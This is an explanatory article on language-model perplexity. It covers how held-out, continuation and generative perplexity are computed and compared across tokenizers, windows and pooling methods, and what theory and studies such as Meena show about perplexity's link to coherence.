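# Held-out perplexity and continuation perplexity: what they measure in language models and what they show about coherence

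## Perplexity, held-out text and coherence: the basic ideas

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Its perplexity on a text is low when it gave high probabilities to the words that actually came next. Speech researchers at IBM introduced the measure in the 1970s, and developers of large language models still use it to follow training runs and compare designs. Computing it takes a text and a model but no human judges, so researchers often use it to grade text that a model has written. It is harder to say whether a low score means that the text is coherent.

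What perplexity measures depends partly on who wrote the text being scored. *Held-out perplexity* is a model's perplexity on human text that its developers kept out of its training data. *Continuation perplexity* is calculated only on the words that follow a given opening, which the model receives as context. *Generative perplexity* is the perplexity that a separate, fixed model assigns to text written by the model under test.

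### From next-token probabilities to perplexity

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of a widely used textbook, introduce the subject with an unfinished sentence about the water of Walden Pond, which is "so beautifully ...". *Blue*, *green* and *clear* are likely next words, and *refrigerator* is not. A language model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary and rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A token is a word or part of a word. Rare words break up into smaller tokens, so the model can score every word in a test text.

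An autoregressive model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of the whole text, by the chain rule of probability:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The rule is exact, and any approximation comes from the model. An n-gram model, the oldest practical kind, conditions only on the last n − 1 tokens, so a trigram model uses two. A current large language model can condition on many thousands of tokens.

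The product shrinks with every token, which means that a long text has a minute probability however predictable it is. Taking logarithms and averaging removes most of the effect of length. The log loss of a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it, and its unit is the nat. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per token:

log loss of token i = −ln P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

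perplexity = exp(average log loss) = P(w₁, …, wₙ)^(−1/n)

Take the four-token text *She opened the door*, with invented but not absurd probabilities:

| Token | Context | Probability | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | (none) | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| opened | She | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| the | She opened | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| door | She opened the | 0.40 | 0.92 |

The losses add up to 8.52 nats, so the average is 2.13 and the perplexity is exp(2.13), or about 8.4. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.0002, and the fourth root of 1/0.0002 is also about 8.4. Most of the loss comes from the first two tokens, when almost any continuation was still possible. If *She opened* is given and only *the door* is scored, the continuation perplexity is about 2.2. Some authors use base-2 logarithms and measure the loss in bits (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The perplexity is the same as long as the exponential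 uses the same base as the logarithm.

A model has a perplexity of 1 if it gives every correct token probability 1, and a perplexity of 50,000 if it spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Perplexity is therefore often described as the effective number of choices at each step. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka advises treating this only as an intuition, since real distributions vary widely from one position to the next.

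A toy language in Jurafsky and Martin's chapter shows how reading perplexity as a number of word choices can mislead. The language has three words, *red*, *green* and *blue*. Model A gives each a probability of one third, and its perplexity on "red red red red blue" is 3. Model B gives *red* 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, and its perplexity on the same text is 1.89. But on "blue green blue green blue" model B's perplexity is 10, even though the language has only three words. Perplexity depends on both the model and the text, and a confident model that is wrong can do worse than one that gives every word equal probability.

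### Why the test text must be new to the model

A model that had memorised a text could give every token in it a probability near 1, so its perplexity on that text would be close to 1 even if it predicted other text badly. Jurafsky and Martin show that even a four-gram model can memorise, using one trained on Shakespeare's works, a corpus of about 885,000 tokens. Only six continuations follow "It cannot be" in the corpus, and one of the sentences they sampled from the model came directly from *King John*.

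Evaluators score a model on text held out of its training data. If test sentences leak into the training data, which is called contamination, the perplexity comes out too low. Repeated testing causes a subtler problem, because a developer who keeps whichever changes lower the test score gradually fits the model to that particular text. Good practice is therefore to use a separate development set for trial runs and to use the test set only once, or a very few times, at the end. The test text must also resemble the language the model is for. Raschka warns that a model that predicts news articles well may still do badly on medical text or program code.

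With these precautions, perplexity can separate better models from worse ones. Jurafsky and Martin trained three models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. The unigram model, which ignores context, had a perplexity of 962. The bigram model, which conditions on one preceding word, had a perplexity of 170, and the trigram model 109.

All these scores rely on teacher forcing, which means scoring each token given the actual preceding tokens and not the ones the model would have produced. The term comes from training. A later chapter of the same textbook, *Large Language Models*, describes how the training procedure discards the model's prediction at each step and supplies the correct history before the model makes the next one. Evaluation on held-out text works the same way. Suppose the model's most probable token after *She opened* is *her*,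 but the actual next token is *the*. The evaluator records the probability of *the*, then has the model predict the next token after *She opened the*. An error at one position therefore never enters the context for the next. Held-out perplexity does not test how a model copes with its own output when it generates text, where each token it produces becomes part of the context for everything after.

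### The unknown floor

A perplexity of 109 sounds poor next to a perfect 1, but 1 is out of reach for any model of a real language. The reason lies in a short identity. Let p be the true distribution of the data, meaning the probabilities with which texts actually occur, and let q be the model's distribution. The cross-entropy H(p, q) is the expected log loss when the data come from p and the predictions from q. Adding and subtracting the logarithm of p splits it in two:

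H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) ln q(x)

= −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

= H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The first term, H(p), is the entropy of the data, the log loss that even a perfect predictor would incur because the text is partly unpredictable. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from data to model, the expected extra log loss from using q to predict text drawn from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. When both terms are measured per token, expected log loss can't fall below H(p), so perplexity can't fall below exp(H(p)). This minimum is above 1 whenever more than one continuation is possible under p.

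Suppose the language of colours really does produce *red* with probability 0.8 and each other colour with probability 0.1, independently at every step. Its entropy is 0.639 nats, so the perplexity floor is exp(0.639), or 1.89, and model B's perplexity equals it. Model A has a cross-entropy of ln 3, or 1.099 nats, of which 0.639 is entropy and 0.460 is the model's own error. The floor applies to the average over long stretches of text, so a single short text can have a lower perplexity. For example, five reds in a row have a perplexity of 1.25 under model B.

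For English, we have samples from p but don't know p itself, so we can't do this subtraction. A perplexity of 20 might be nearly perfect on one corpus and mediocre on another. We can still compare two models on the same test text, split into the same tokens, because the entropy term is the same for both and cancels. The difference in their average log loss then estimates the difference in their KL divergence. The identity also assumes that people wrote the text. If a model wrote it, p and q swap places and the sum has a different meaning.

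In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, tried to estimate the floor using a human guesser instead of a model. The subject guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter. After each wrong guess, Shannon supplied the correct letter and the subject continued, a procedure now called teacher forcing. The subject guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly, and the errors clustered at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were plausible. In a second version, the subject kept guessing each symbol until it was right, and got 79 of 102 on the first guess and 8 on the second.

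Shannon saw that the list of guess numbers carries as much information as the passage itself, because an identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could rebuild the text from the numbers alone. How often each guess number occurs therefore sets upper and lower limits on the text's entropy. With no context, the upper limit was about 4 bits per letter. With about 100 preceding letters known, the entropy was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. These figures are rough because Shannon used only a hundred samples for each context length, and he proved the lower limit only for an ideal guesser. Much of a text's coherence depends on structure across paragraphs and chapters. Shannon thought that including this structure might make English even more predictable, but that the numbers became erratic at such lengths and depended more on the kind of text.

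*An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1992) reports that a word trigram model had a cross-entropy of 1.75 bits per character on a balanced sample of English. Cross-entropy is never lower than entropy, so this figure is an upper bound on the entropy of English. A better model lowers the bound, but no model's score can show how far the bound is above the true entropy.

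The term "perplexity" came from speech recognition. A recogniser like those Frederick Jelinek's group built at IBM searches for the word string that best combines the probability of the recorded sound given the words with the probability that a speaker would say those words. The language model supplies the second probability. In 1977 Jelinek and colleagues wanted to measure how hard a recognition task was. They used counterexamples to show that vocabulary size and the number of words that may legally come next were both inadequate measures, and proposed perplexity as a measure of "equivalent choice". Two tasks in their table had vocabularies of 1,000 and 1,011 words, but word perplexities of 21.11 and 6.41. They conceded that perplexity also had weaknesses.

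Perplexity was first used to describe the task, which corresponds to the entropy term of the identity. Model builders later held the text fixed and used perplexity to evaluate the model. Any single perplexity figure still reflects both the task and the model.

### Fluency and coherence

Fluency is how grammatical and natural a text is from phrase to phrase. NYU's *Language models*, a set of course notes, equates it with how likely a native speaker would be to produce the sentences. That is close to what a language model estimates, so some link between perplexity and fluency is there almost by definition. Coherence is how well the sentences of a text fit together in reference, topic, order, cause and consistency, and here the link is much less obvious. The following passage, invented for the purpose, is fluent and incoherent:

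> Anna had never owned a dog. Her dog woke her at six on Tuesday, and because it was raining, the village had two churches. He agreed with her completely. Copper is an excellent conductor of electricity. She locked the front door behind her, walked to the station and got out of bed.

The grammar is correct. The dog contradicts the first sentence (consistency), and rain does not explain churches (cause). *He* refers to nobody (reference). The copper is unrelated to Anna's morning (topic), and she gets out of bed after reaching the station (order).

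*CoheSentia* (2023), a benchmark for judging the coherence of generated text, uses the linguist Tanya Reinhart's 1980 definition, which sets three conditions for a coherent text. Its sentences must have formal connections (cohesion), each must agree logically with those before it (consistency), and all must be relevant to the topic and the situation (relevance). *A Novel Computational and Modeling Foundation for Automatic Coherence Assessment* (2023) distinguishes cohesion, which involves surface forms such as pronouns and connectives, from coherence, which concerns meaning and the flow of ideas. Anna's story, for example, has a *because* in the right grammatical place, but this formal connection doesn't make the story coherent. In her lecture notes, the computational linguist Julia Hockenmaier also distinguishes local coherence, between neighbouring sentences, from the global coherence of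 a whole text.

The trigram model shows how far perplexity can fall without any of this. It conditions only on the previous two words, so shuffling the sentences of a text could change its probabilities only for the first two words of each sentence. It cannot use a name, topic or claim from earlier in the text. It still cut perplexity on the *Wall Street Journal* from 962 to 109. Jurafsky and Martin also sampled from a trigram model of Jane Austen, which produced "a smile of associating and now and then I bowed", where every few words sound like Austen. A large language model isn't limited to two words of context. It can condition on the whole of Anna's story, and it could well give *Her dog* a lower probability because of the sentence before. Experiments are needed to find out how much lower, and whether the difference survives averaging over all the other tokens.

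## How held-out perplexity is computed and when two figures can be compared

To compute held-out perplexity, an evaluator chooses a corpus, splits it into tokens, divides the tokens into windows short enough for the model, scores them and combines the losses. Most of these steps involve choices that can change the perplexity even if the model stays the same, and some determine whether the perplexity could reflect coherence.

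### Choosing the corpus

*Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that measures perplexity separately on 546 kinds of English text and code. It reports that the same model could have a perplexity of 14 on academic papers from one collection and 391,171 on arXiv papers from another, although the two collections cover overlapping material. Gaps like this can come from how the collectors processed the files as well as from the papers' content.

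Older test sets have been processed in ways that affect perplexity. In the Penn Treebank, a classic set of *Wall Street Journal* articles, a single "unknown" token replaces uncommon words. That token is much easier to predict than the rare word it replaced, so perplexity is lower than it would be on the original articles. Other artefacts raise perplexity for a model trained on ordinary text. When OpenAI's researchers reversed such artefacts before scoring GPT-2, their 2019 language model, its perplexity fell by 2.5 to 5 points.

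The corpus also limits which of a model's abilities perplexity can measure. Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013), in *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*, released a corpus of about 0.8 billion words, mostly news, with a test set of 159,658 words. They removed duplicate sentences and shuffled the rest. The sentence before any given sentence is therefore a random one from the corpus, and even a perfect predictor would gain almost nothing by reading it. As a result, no score on this benchmark can reflect coherence across sentences. Chelba and colleagues themselves warned that the benchmark was no use for models of long context.

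Language models still improved greatly on the One Billion Word Benchmark, even though its sentences are shuffled. A 5-gram model had a perplexity of 67.6, the best single neural network 51.3, and a weighted combination of models 43.8. All of this progress came from better prediction within sentences. *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016) describes feeding the shuffled sentences to a network as continuous streams, so anything the network carried over from the previous sentence came from unrelated text. GPT-2 improved on the best published results on seven of eight datasets but did much worse than earlier models on this one, which its developers attributed partly to the shuffling.

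Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026) note in *Generative Frontiers* that the benchmark still appears in likelihood tests of diffusion language models. These models don't have to generate text from left to right, and researchers usually report only a bound on their perplexity.

Contamination can occur even when test documents are set aside, because web text is often duplicated. A near-copy of a test article may appear on another site, or an unrelated page may quote it at length. Magnusson and colleagues cite earlier work in which near-duplicates in the training data made perplexity on the affected test documents several points too low.

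Their own remedy is to search the training data for paragraphs that exactly match a test paragraph and delete every document that contains one. They skip paragraphs under 13 tokens because short strings can match by coincidence. This removed between 0.002% and 2.753% of documents from the six corpora they tried. The search misses paraphrases, and the researchers exempted program code, where short lines recur constantly. It also tends to delete long documents that people often quote, such as Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, so they advise caution about using it for models meant for the public. Outsiders can't run the search on a model whose developer keeps its training data secret.

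### Tokens and bytes

The next step is to split the text into tokens. Every model comes with its own tokenizer, the program that does the splitting, and perplexity is an average per token. Two models with different tokenizers therefore divide their total loss by different numbers. Suppose that two models score the same 1,000 bytes of text (a byte is one character in plain English text):

| | Model A | Model B |
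|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 200 |
| Total log loss (nats) | 750 | 720 |
| Average log loss per token | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Perplexity | 20.1 | 36.6 |
| Bits per byte | 1.08 | 1.04 |

Model A's perplexity is much lower, but model B gave the whole text a higher probability, since its total loss is 30 nats smaller. Perplexity ranks the models in the wrong order because model B's tokens are longer, so each one accounts for more of the text's uncertainty.

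The usual repair is to divide the total loss by a quantity that belongs to the text and not to the tokenizer. Dividing by bytes, and by ln 2 to convert nats to bits, gives

bits per byte = total log loss / (number of bytes × ln 2)

= (tokens / bytes) × (average log loss per token / ln 2)

For model A this is 750 / (1,000 × 0.693), or 1.08. *zip2zip* (2025), a study of tokenizers that adapt while a model is running, uses a related measure, byte-level perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per byte. This equals the ordinary perplexity raised to the power 1/(bytes per token). Model A's byte-level perplexity is 2.12 and model B's is 2.05, so their order is the same as before.

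The same predictions can have very different perplexities depending on the unit used. The Gradient's *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling* gives a conversion for a dataset averaging 5.6 characters per word. At 1.2 bits per character, a model has a perplexity of 2.3 per character and about 105 per word.

Recent papers mostly follow this practice when tokenizers differ. *Byte Language Models* (2026) reports bits per byte on the 18,523 documents that the developers of the open model OLMo 3 used to track its training. *MDL-Calibrated Significance-Gain Pair Encoding* (2026) uses bits per character as its main measure and perplexity, which depends on the tokenizer, as a secondary one.

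A standard evaluation slightly understates the probability of a text, and so overstates the total loss, because it counts only the split that the tokenizer produces. If the tokenizer splits *raining* into *rain* + *ing*, the evaluation ignores the probability the model gives to other splits that spell the same word, such as *ra* + *in* + *ing*. Magnusson and colleagues cite measurements in which the difference is typically under 0.5%.

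A more serious objection appears in Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*. Many researchers describe bits per byte as independent of the tokenizer, and Schaeffer and Koyejo show that it isn't. They consider models that have learned nothing and give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Each token then costs log₂ V bits, where V is the size of the vocabulary, so

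bits per byte (untrained) = (tokens / bytes) × log₂ V

A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens but more bits for each, and the two effects don't cancel. With byte-pair encoding, which commonly builds vocabularies by merging frequent sequences, the score before training is best at about 24,000 tokens for English web text, 504 for Hindi and about 117,000 for Russian. Two released tokenizers with vocabularies of 200,000, one of which allows tokens to span several words, differed by 0.88 bits per byte on English before training. These figures don't show how much of that difference remains after training, but it is far larger than the 0.04 between models A and B.

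The head start comes from the tokenizer, which has already been fitted to text. Byte-pair encoding turns frequent strings into single tokens, so even a uniform guess over tokens gives common text a higher probability than gibberish of the same length. A tokenizer that cuts text into blocks of a fixed number of bytes isn't fitted to any text, and an untrained model that uses it scores exactly 8 bits per byte whatever the block length.

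Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no other metric can solve the problem completely. Ideally, a metric would meet three conditions. First, with the tokenizer fixed, only the true distribution of the data would get the best expected score. Second, two systems that agreed on the probability of every text would get the same score. Third, untrained models would tie whatever their tokenizers. These conditions conflict. Suppose the untrained models for tokenizers A and B make different predictions, and the data follow the predictions of A's untrained model. Another model using tokenizer A could copy the predictions of B's untrained model. By the first condition, this copy must score worse than A's untrained model. By the second, it must score the same as B's untrained model. The two untrained models therefore can't tie, which violates the third condition.

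Bits per byte can be compared across models with different tokenizers. Another measure, the unigram-normalised loss, subtracts the loss of a model that predicts each token only from how often it occurs. Its proponents reported a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character across their runs. But those runs mixed small and large models, and large models do better on both measures. When Schaeffer and Koyejo removed the effect of model size, the correlation fell to 0.057.

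Model B's lower score therefore shows that its tokenizer and network together predict the text better, which may be all that matters to someone choosing between two finished systems. It doesn't show that B has the better network. To find that out, a researcher would have to train both networks with the same tokenizer, as Magnusson and colleagues recommend wherever possible.

### Windows and document boundaries

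A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once. GPT-2's limit is 1,024, far fewer than most test corpora contain, so the evaluator has to cut the text into windows. Tokens near the start of a window have little context before them.

Hugging Face's documentation page *Perplexity of fixed-length models* shows how much the amount of context matters. The simplest method cuts the corpus into windows that don't overlap, so a token has about 512 tokens of context on average, and the first tokens in each window have almost none. With a sliding window, the evaluator instead moves the window forward by a fixed number of tokens, called the stride, and scores only the tokens that no earlier window has scored, using the rest as context. With a stride of 512, nearly every scored token has at least 512 tokens of context, and the average is about 768.

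Hugging Face tested the large version of GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. Its perplexity was 19.44 when the windows did not overlap and 16.44 with a stride of 512 tokens. Both runs used the same model, articles and tokenizer. The GPT-2 paper had reported 19.93, close to the figure without overlap, so a researcher who scored a new model with a sliding window and compared it with the published figure could mistake a three-point drop caused by extra context for a better model. A stride of one token would give each prediction the most context possible, but it requires running the model once for every token in the corpus. The code masks the context tokens to leave them out of the loss, and an evaluator can use the same masking to score only the end of a passage.

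Evaluators also choose how to handle document boundaries. Some join documents end to end and fill each window completely, which is convenient because developers usually prepare training data that way. Magnusson and colleagues score each document separately. They argue that joining documents from the same source lets the model use information from one to predict the next, which is a different task from predicting a document on its own. For long documents, they use non-overlapping windows because overlap requires more computation.

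The window limits what perplexity can show about coherence, because a contradiction between a novel's first and last chapters can't affect the score if the two chapters never share a window. Cutting the text into non-overlapping windows also leaves many tokens without the earlier sentences that would make them predictable. The Gradient therefore asks authors to state the context length with every perplexity, and *zip2zip*, for example, reports its window of 1,024 tokens with its results. llama.cpp's *Perplexity* warns that figures from llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, aren't directly comparable with those of other projects, because the values depend so much on details of the software.

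### Pooling the losses

With a loss for every token, the evaluator still has to combine them. The standard definition adds up the losses over all documents, divides by the total number of tokens and only then takes the exponential. A tempting shortcut is to compute a perplexity for each text and average those. The results can be very different. Suppose that models C and D share a tokenizer and score one text of 900 tokens and another of 100:

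| | Average loss, long text | Average loss, short text | Pooled perplexity | Mean of the two perplexities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 2.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 77.9 |
| Model D | 2.2 | 4.0 | 10.8 | 31.8 |

Model C is slightly better than model D by the pooled figure and far worse by the mean. Pooling gives the long text nine times the weight of the short one. The mean weights both texts equally, but the exponential inflates high losses, so one difficult text can dominate the average. For example, the mean of 14 and 391,171, the two academic-paper figures from *Paloma*, is 195,593, which is far from both. To weight texts equally without this distortion, an evaluator can average the per-text log losses before taking the exponential, which gives 33.1 for model C and 22.2 for model D.

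All of these are valid, but they measure different things, so two figures are comparable only if both evaluators pooled in the same way. Software can accidentally introduce the same problem by averaging the loss of each window, because the last window is usually shorter. Hugging Face's code avoids this by weighting each window's average loss by the number of tokens scored in that window.

### When a small difference is real

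Even when two evaluations match in every respect, a small difference in perplexity may not hold on another sample of test text. Magnusson and colleagues drew 20 random subsamples of a web corpus at each of several sizes and scored them with a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The variance of the perplexity shrank steadily as the samples grew, and on this basis they set a target of at least a million tokens for each source and 100,000 for each narrower domain. But a token count can overstate how representative a sample is, since some of their domains, especially books, reach the target with only a few dozen documents.

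Comparing two models on the same text removes most of this uncertainty, because a passage that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. The variance of a difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

and when the two scores rise and fall together, the last term cancels nearly all of the first two. The developers of llama.cpp compared two copies of Meta's LLaMA 3 8B that stored the model's weights in slightly different 16-bit number formats. The perplexities were 6.225 and 6.228, each with an uncertainty of 0.038. Treated as separate measurements, they are indistinguishable. But the scores had a correlation of 99.99%, and the paired difference was 0.0025 with an uncertainty of only 0.0005, nearly five times smaller than the difference itself. The change of format really did raise perplexity on this text, by about 0.04%. It hardly matters in practice, since the two copies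 had the same most probable token at 99.7% of positions.

Calculations like this can be too optimistic if they treat tokens as independent, since losses within a document tend to be related. Resampling whole documents is safer. In a paired bootstrap, the evaluator draws a random set of test items with replacement, scores both models on it, records the difference and repeats. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) does this 1,000 times for perplexity and other measures, and counts a difference as significant if the middle 95% of the recorded differences excludes zero.

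A bootstrap over test items measures only the uncertainty from the choice of text. Comparisons between training methods also contain noise from training itself, because the same method gives a slightly different model each time. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained ten models that differed only in their random starting weights and ten that differed only in the order of the training data. Across benchmarks, both kinds of variation closely tracked the variation among the last few saved versions of a single training run (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). Researchers who can do only one run can therefore use its last few versions to estimate the noise roughly, without training more models. The study also found that scoring benchmarks by perplexity instead of accuracy can make comparisons between small models more reliable.

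Repeating the training is still better where the budget allows. Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, tested whether a component they had added to two families of models harmed prediction. They trained each version three times with different random seeds, compared it with the matching unmodified model, and decided in advance to tolerate a rise in perplexity of up to 1%. In one family perplexity rose by 0.19%, with a 95% interval from 0.12% to 0.25%. In the other it fell by 0.06%, with an interval from −0.45% to 0.32%. The rise in the first family is probably real, but it is well inside the tolerance. The second family also meets the tolerance, because its whole interval lies below 1%. Including zero would not be enough to show this, since an interval from −3% to 3% also includes zero but extends to three times the tolerated rise.

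## What a lower held-out perplexity says about a model

If a fair comparison shows that one model has a lower held-out perplexity than another, that model's probabilities are closer to those of the human text in the test set. This doesn't show that the model also writes more coherent text, because held-out perplexity involves no text written by the model. Theory guarantees a link between held-out perplexity and coherence only when a model is almost perfect, so most of what we know about ordinary models comes from experiments.

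### A limit on every judge of coherence

Imagine a judge, either a person or a program, who reads a text and answers yes or no to the question "Is this coherent?" We can compare how often the judge answers yes for human texts and for a model's texts. The total variation distance is the largest difference that any judge could produce, whatever the question. Pinsker's inequality limits it:

total variation ≤ √(KL(p‖q) / 2)

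The KL divergence here is for whole texts. If it is 0.02 nats, the limit is √0.01, or 0.1. A judge who calls 95% of human texts coherent must call at least 85% of the model's texts coherent. A judge who tries to sort an equal mixture of human and model texts will be right at most 55% of the time. The limit holds for every judge, so it applies to coherence however we define it. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, use the inequality to explain why training on log loss works well when the KL divergence is small.

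However, KL divergence adds up over a text. A gap of 0.01 nats per token, or about 1% in perplexity, comes to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. Pinsker's limit on the difference between two rates is then √5, or about 2.2. Two rates can't differ by more than 1, so the inequality is uninformative once the divergence reaches 2 nats per text. To keep the limit at 0.1 for a text of 1,000 tokens, a model would have to be within 0.00002 nats per token of the true distribution. That is 0.002% in perplexity, a twentieth of the rise that the developers of llama.cpp measured when they changed a model's number format. Since nobody knows the entropy of English, nobody could tell from a perplexity score that a model was this close.

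A judge who sees only a short stretch of model text is easier to satisfy. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, consider a judge who reads a human opening and then k more tokens, written either by the human or by the model. Averaged over all positions in the text, the difference in the judge's verdicts is at most

√(k × KL per token / 2)

With a gap of 0.01 nats per token, the limit is 0.1 for two tokens, 0.5 for fifty and 1 for two hundred. A given perplexity therefore guarantees much more about phrases than about paragraphs.

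In the other direction, Cao and Vempala prove that if a judge can tell a model's k-token continuations from human ones with an advantage of α, some other model has a loss at least α²/(4k) lower per token. To construct it, they divide the text into blocks of k tokens, reduce the probability of blocks that the judge associates with the original model, and rescale. *Why GANs are overkill for NLP* (2022) had already shown the same connection between telling texts apart and lowering log loss, without the blocks. If a judge rejects a model's 100-token continuations 30 percentage points more often than human ones, correcting this obvious fault is guaranteed to lower the loss by only 0.09/400, or about 0.0002 nats per token, which lowers perplexity by about 0.02%. The actual improvement may be larger.

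Cao and Vempala use this result to explain how next-token prediction could produce coherent documents. They study recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. If a small network acting as a judge could tell the model's text from real text, a slightly larger model could incorporate that judge and have a lower loss. So at a size where a slightly larger model would barely lower the loss, the model with the lowest loss must produce text that no such judge can spot. The size needed grows with the length of the judge's window but not with the length of the document. The proof assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss at each size, which real training may not do, and its bound on computing time grows exponentially with the window's length. The proof doesn't give a perplexity below which a model's text must be coherent.

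### How perplexity and the quality of text can come apart

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, present a simple argument that a model can have excellent log loss and terrible output. They were writing about images, but the argument works equally well for text. Take a good model p and a model q that produces noise. Build a third model that uses p for 1% of its texts and q for the other 99%. For any text x, its log loss satisfies

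−ln[0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x)] ≤ −ln[0.01 p(x)] = −ln p(x) + ln 100

The mixture's total log loss on the text is therefore at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, higher than the good model's. Over 1,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0046 nats per token. If the good model's perplexity is 20, the mixture's is at most 20.09, even though 99 of every 100 texts it generates are noise.

A model can also write coherently and have a high held-out perplexity. A program that stores its training texts and replays one at random produces text as coherent as the originals, but it gives every new text a probability of zero, so its held-out perplexity is infinite. If we use this program in place of the noise in the mixture, 99% of the output is human text, and the loss is again at most 4.6 nats worse than the good model's. Two models can thus have perplexities within 0.5% of each other even though one produces almost all noise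 and the other almost all human prose.

Log loss heavily penalises a model for giving too little probability to text people wrote, but hardly penalises it for giving some probability to text nobody would write.

The noisy mixture's fault matters less when it has an opening to continue. Theis and colleagues show that the mixture's predictions quickly come to depend on whichever component gives the opening a higher probability. Suppose the noise is uniform over 50,000 tokens, for a loss of 10.8 nats per token, and the good model's loss on human text is 3 nats per token. The odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of the noise. After one human token they are about 25 to 1 in favour of the good model, and after two about 60,000 to 1. The mixture then continues the text almost exactly as the good model would. It produces noise only when it has no opening, so the fault barely affects held-out perplexity,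 which is measured with human text as context.

Faults spread throughout a text are harder to avoid. If a model follows p but has a 1% chance of emitting a random token at every step, its loss rises by at most −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, per token. A text of 1,000 tokens will still contain about ten random tokens, even after a good opening. Pinsker's inequality gave no information about texts of that length at this same gap.

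Low log loss can also mean that a model has learned the faults of its corpus. Kang and Hashimoto checked 300 headlines from Gigaword, a dataset for training models to write a headline from the start of a news article. They found that 35% of the headlines contained facts missing from the text supplied, such as the day of the week. These headlines had an average log loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest. A model can lower its loss on them only by learning to add facts that aren't in the text. When Kang and Hashimoto trained a model to ignore the examples with the highest losses, its summaries were rated more factually accurate than those of models trained in the standard way, and as accurate as those written by humans.

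### Ratings of a chatbot's replies

People don't train models to emit noise 99% of the time, so these constructions don't show how perplexity and coherence are related in the models people do train. The best-known evidence that lower perplexity goes with greater coherence comes from Google's chatbot Meena. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained many versions of Meena on 40 billion words of social media conversations. The versions differed in number of layers, training time and architecture, among other things. The best version had 2.6 billion parameters and a test perplexity of 10.2, with a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens.

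Crowd workers judged whether each reply made sense in context, and were told to mark anything confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong. If a reply made sense, they also judged whether it was specific to the conversation. The second question was needed because a simple program that answered "I don't know" to questions and "ok" to everything else had 70% of its replies judged to make sense. The researchers averaged the two percentages into a single score. They tested replies to 1,477 fixed conversations of one to three turns, and also had people hold about 100 free conversations with each version, each lasting at least 14 turns.

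On the fixed conversations, perplexity accounted for 93% of the variance in sensibleness and 94% in specificity. In the free chats, it accounted for 93% of the variance in the combined score. The version with the lowest perplexity had a combined score of 72%, compared with 86% for people talking to each other. Adiwardana and colleagues did not know whether scores would keep rising as perplexity fell further.

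The researchers used the same decoding method, the procedure for choosing tokens from the model's probabilities, for every version. Changing it changed the scores but not the perplexity. The standard method sampled 20 candidates for each reply and kept the most probable, which scored about 10 points higher than sampling only one. Restricting each choice to the 40 most probable tokens and changing how strongly sampling favoured probable tokens raised the best version from 72% to 74%. A rule that discarded replies repeating earlier turns then raised it to 79%. The increase from 72% to 79% closed half the gap to the human score, and it came from changes that held-out perplexity can't measure.

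Versions with higher perplexity often contradicted themselves within a single reply, as in "I like pizza, but I don't like it". Better prediction mostly removed this fault, but in about a third of the best version's free conversations, replies towards the end still repeated earlier ones. The raters' judgements were fairly rough, since they agreed on sensibleness only 76% of the time. The strong correlation is between averages for whole models, so it doesn't show that the more probable of two replies is the better one.

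### Why the correlation depends on the models compared

The share of the variance in ratings that perplexity accounts for depends on how much the models in a study differ. Suppose that ratings follow perplexity along a straight line, with a standard deviation of 2 points around it. If the models differ so much that the ratings predicted by the line have a standard deviation of 8 points, perplexity accounts for 64/(64 + 4), or 94%, of the variance. If the models are so similar that the predicted ratings have a standard deviation of only 1 point, it accounts for 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, even though the line and the scatter around it are the same. A correlation across weak and strong versions of one chatbot is therefore weak evidence of which of two nearly equal models writes better.

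Models with equal loss can also differ in ways that become visible only when someone trains them further. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, demonstrated this with masked language models, which predict a hidden token from the text on both sides. They trained the models on sentences from an artificial grammar, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss, which was 3.196 nats. They then tested how well a simple classifier could recover features of the grammar from each model's internal representations:

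| Model | Loss (nats) | Task A accuracy | Task B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to harm the tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

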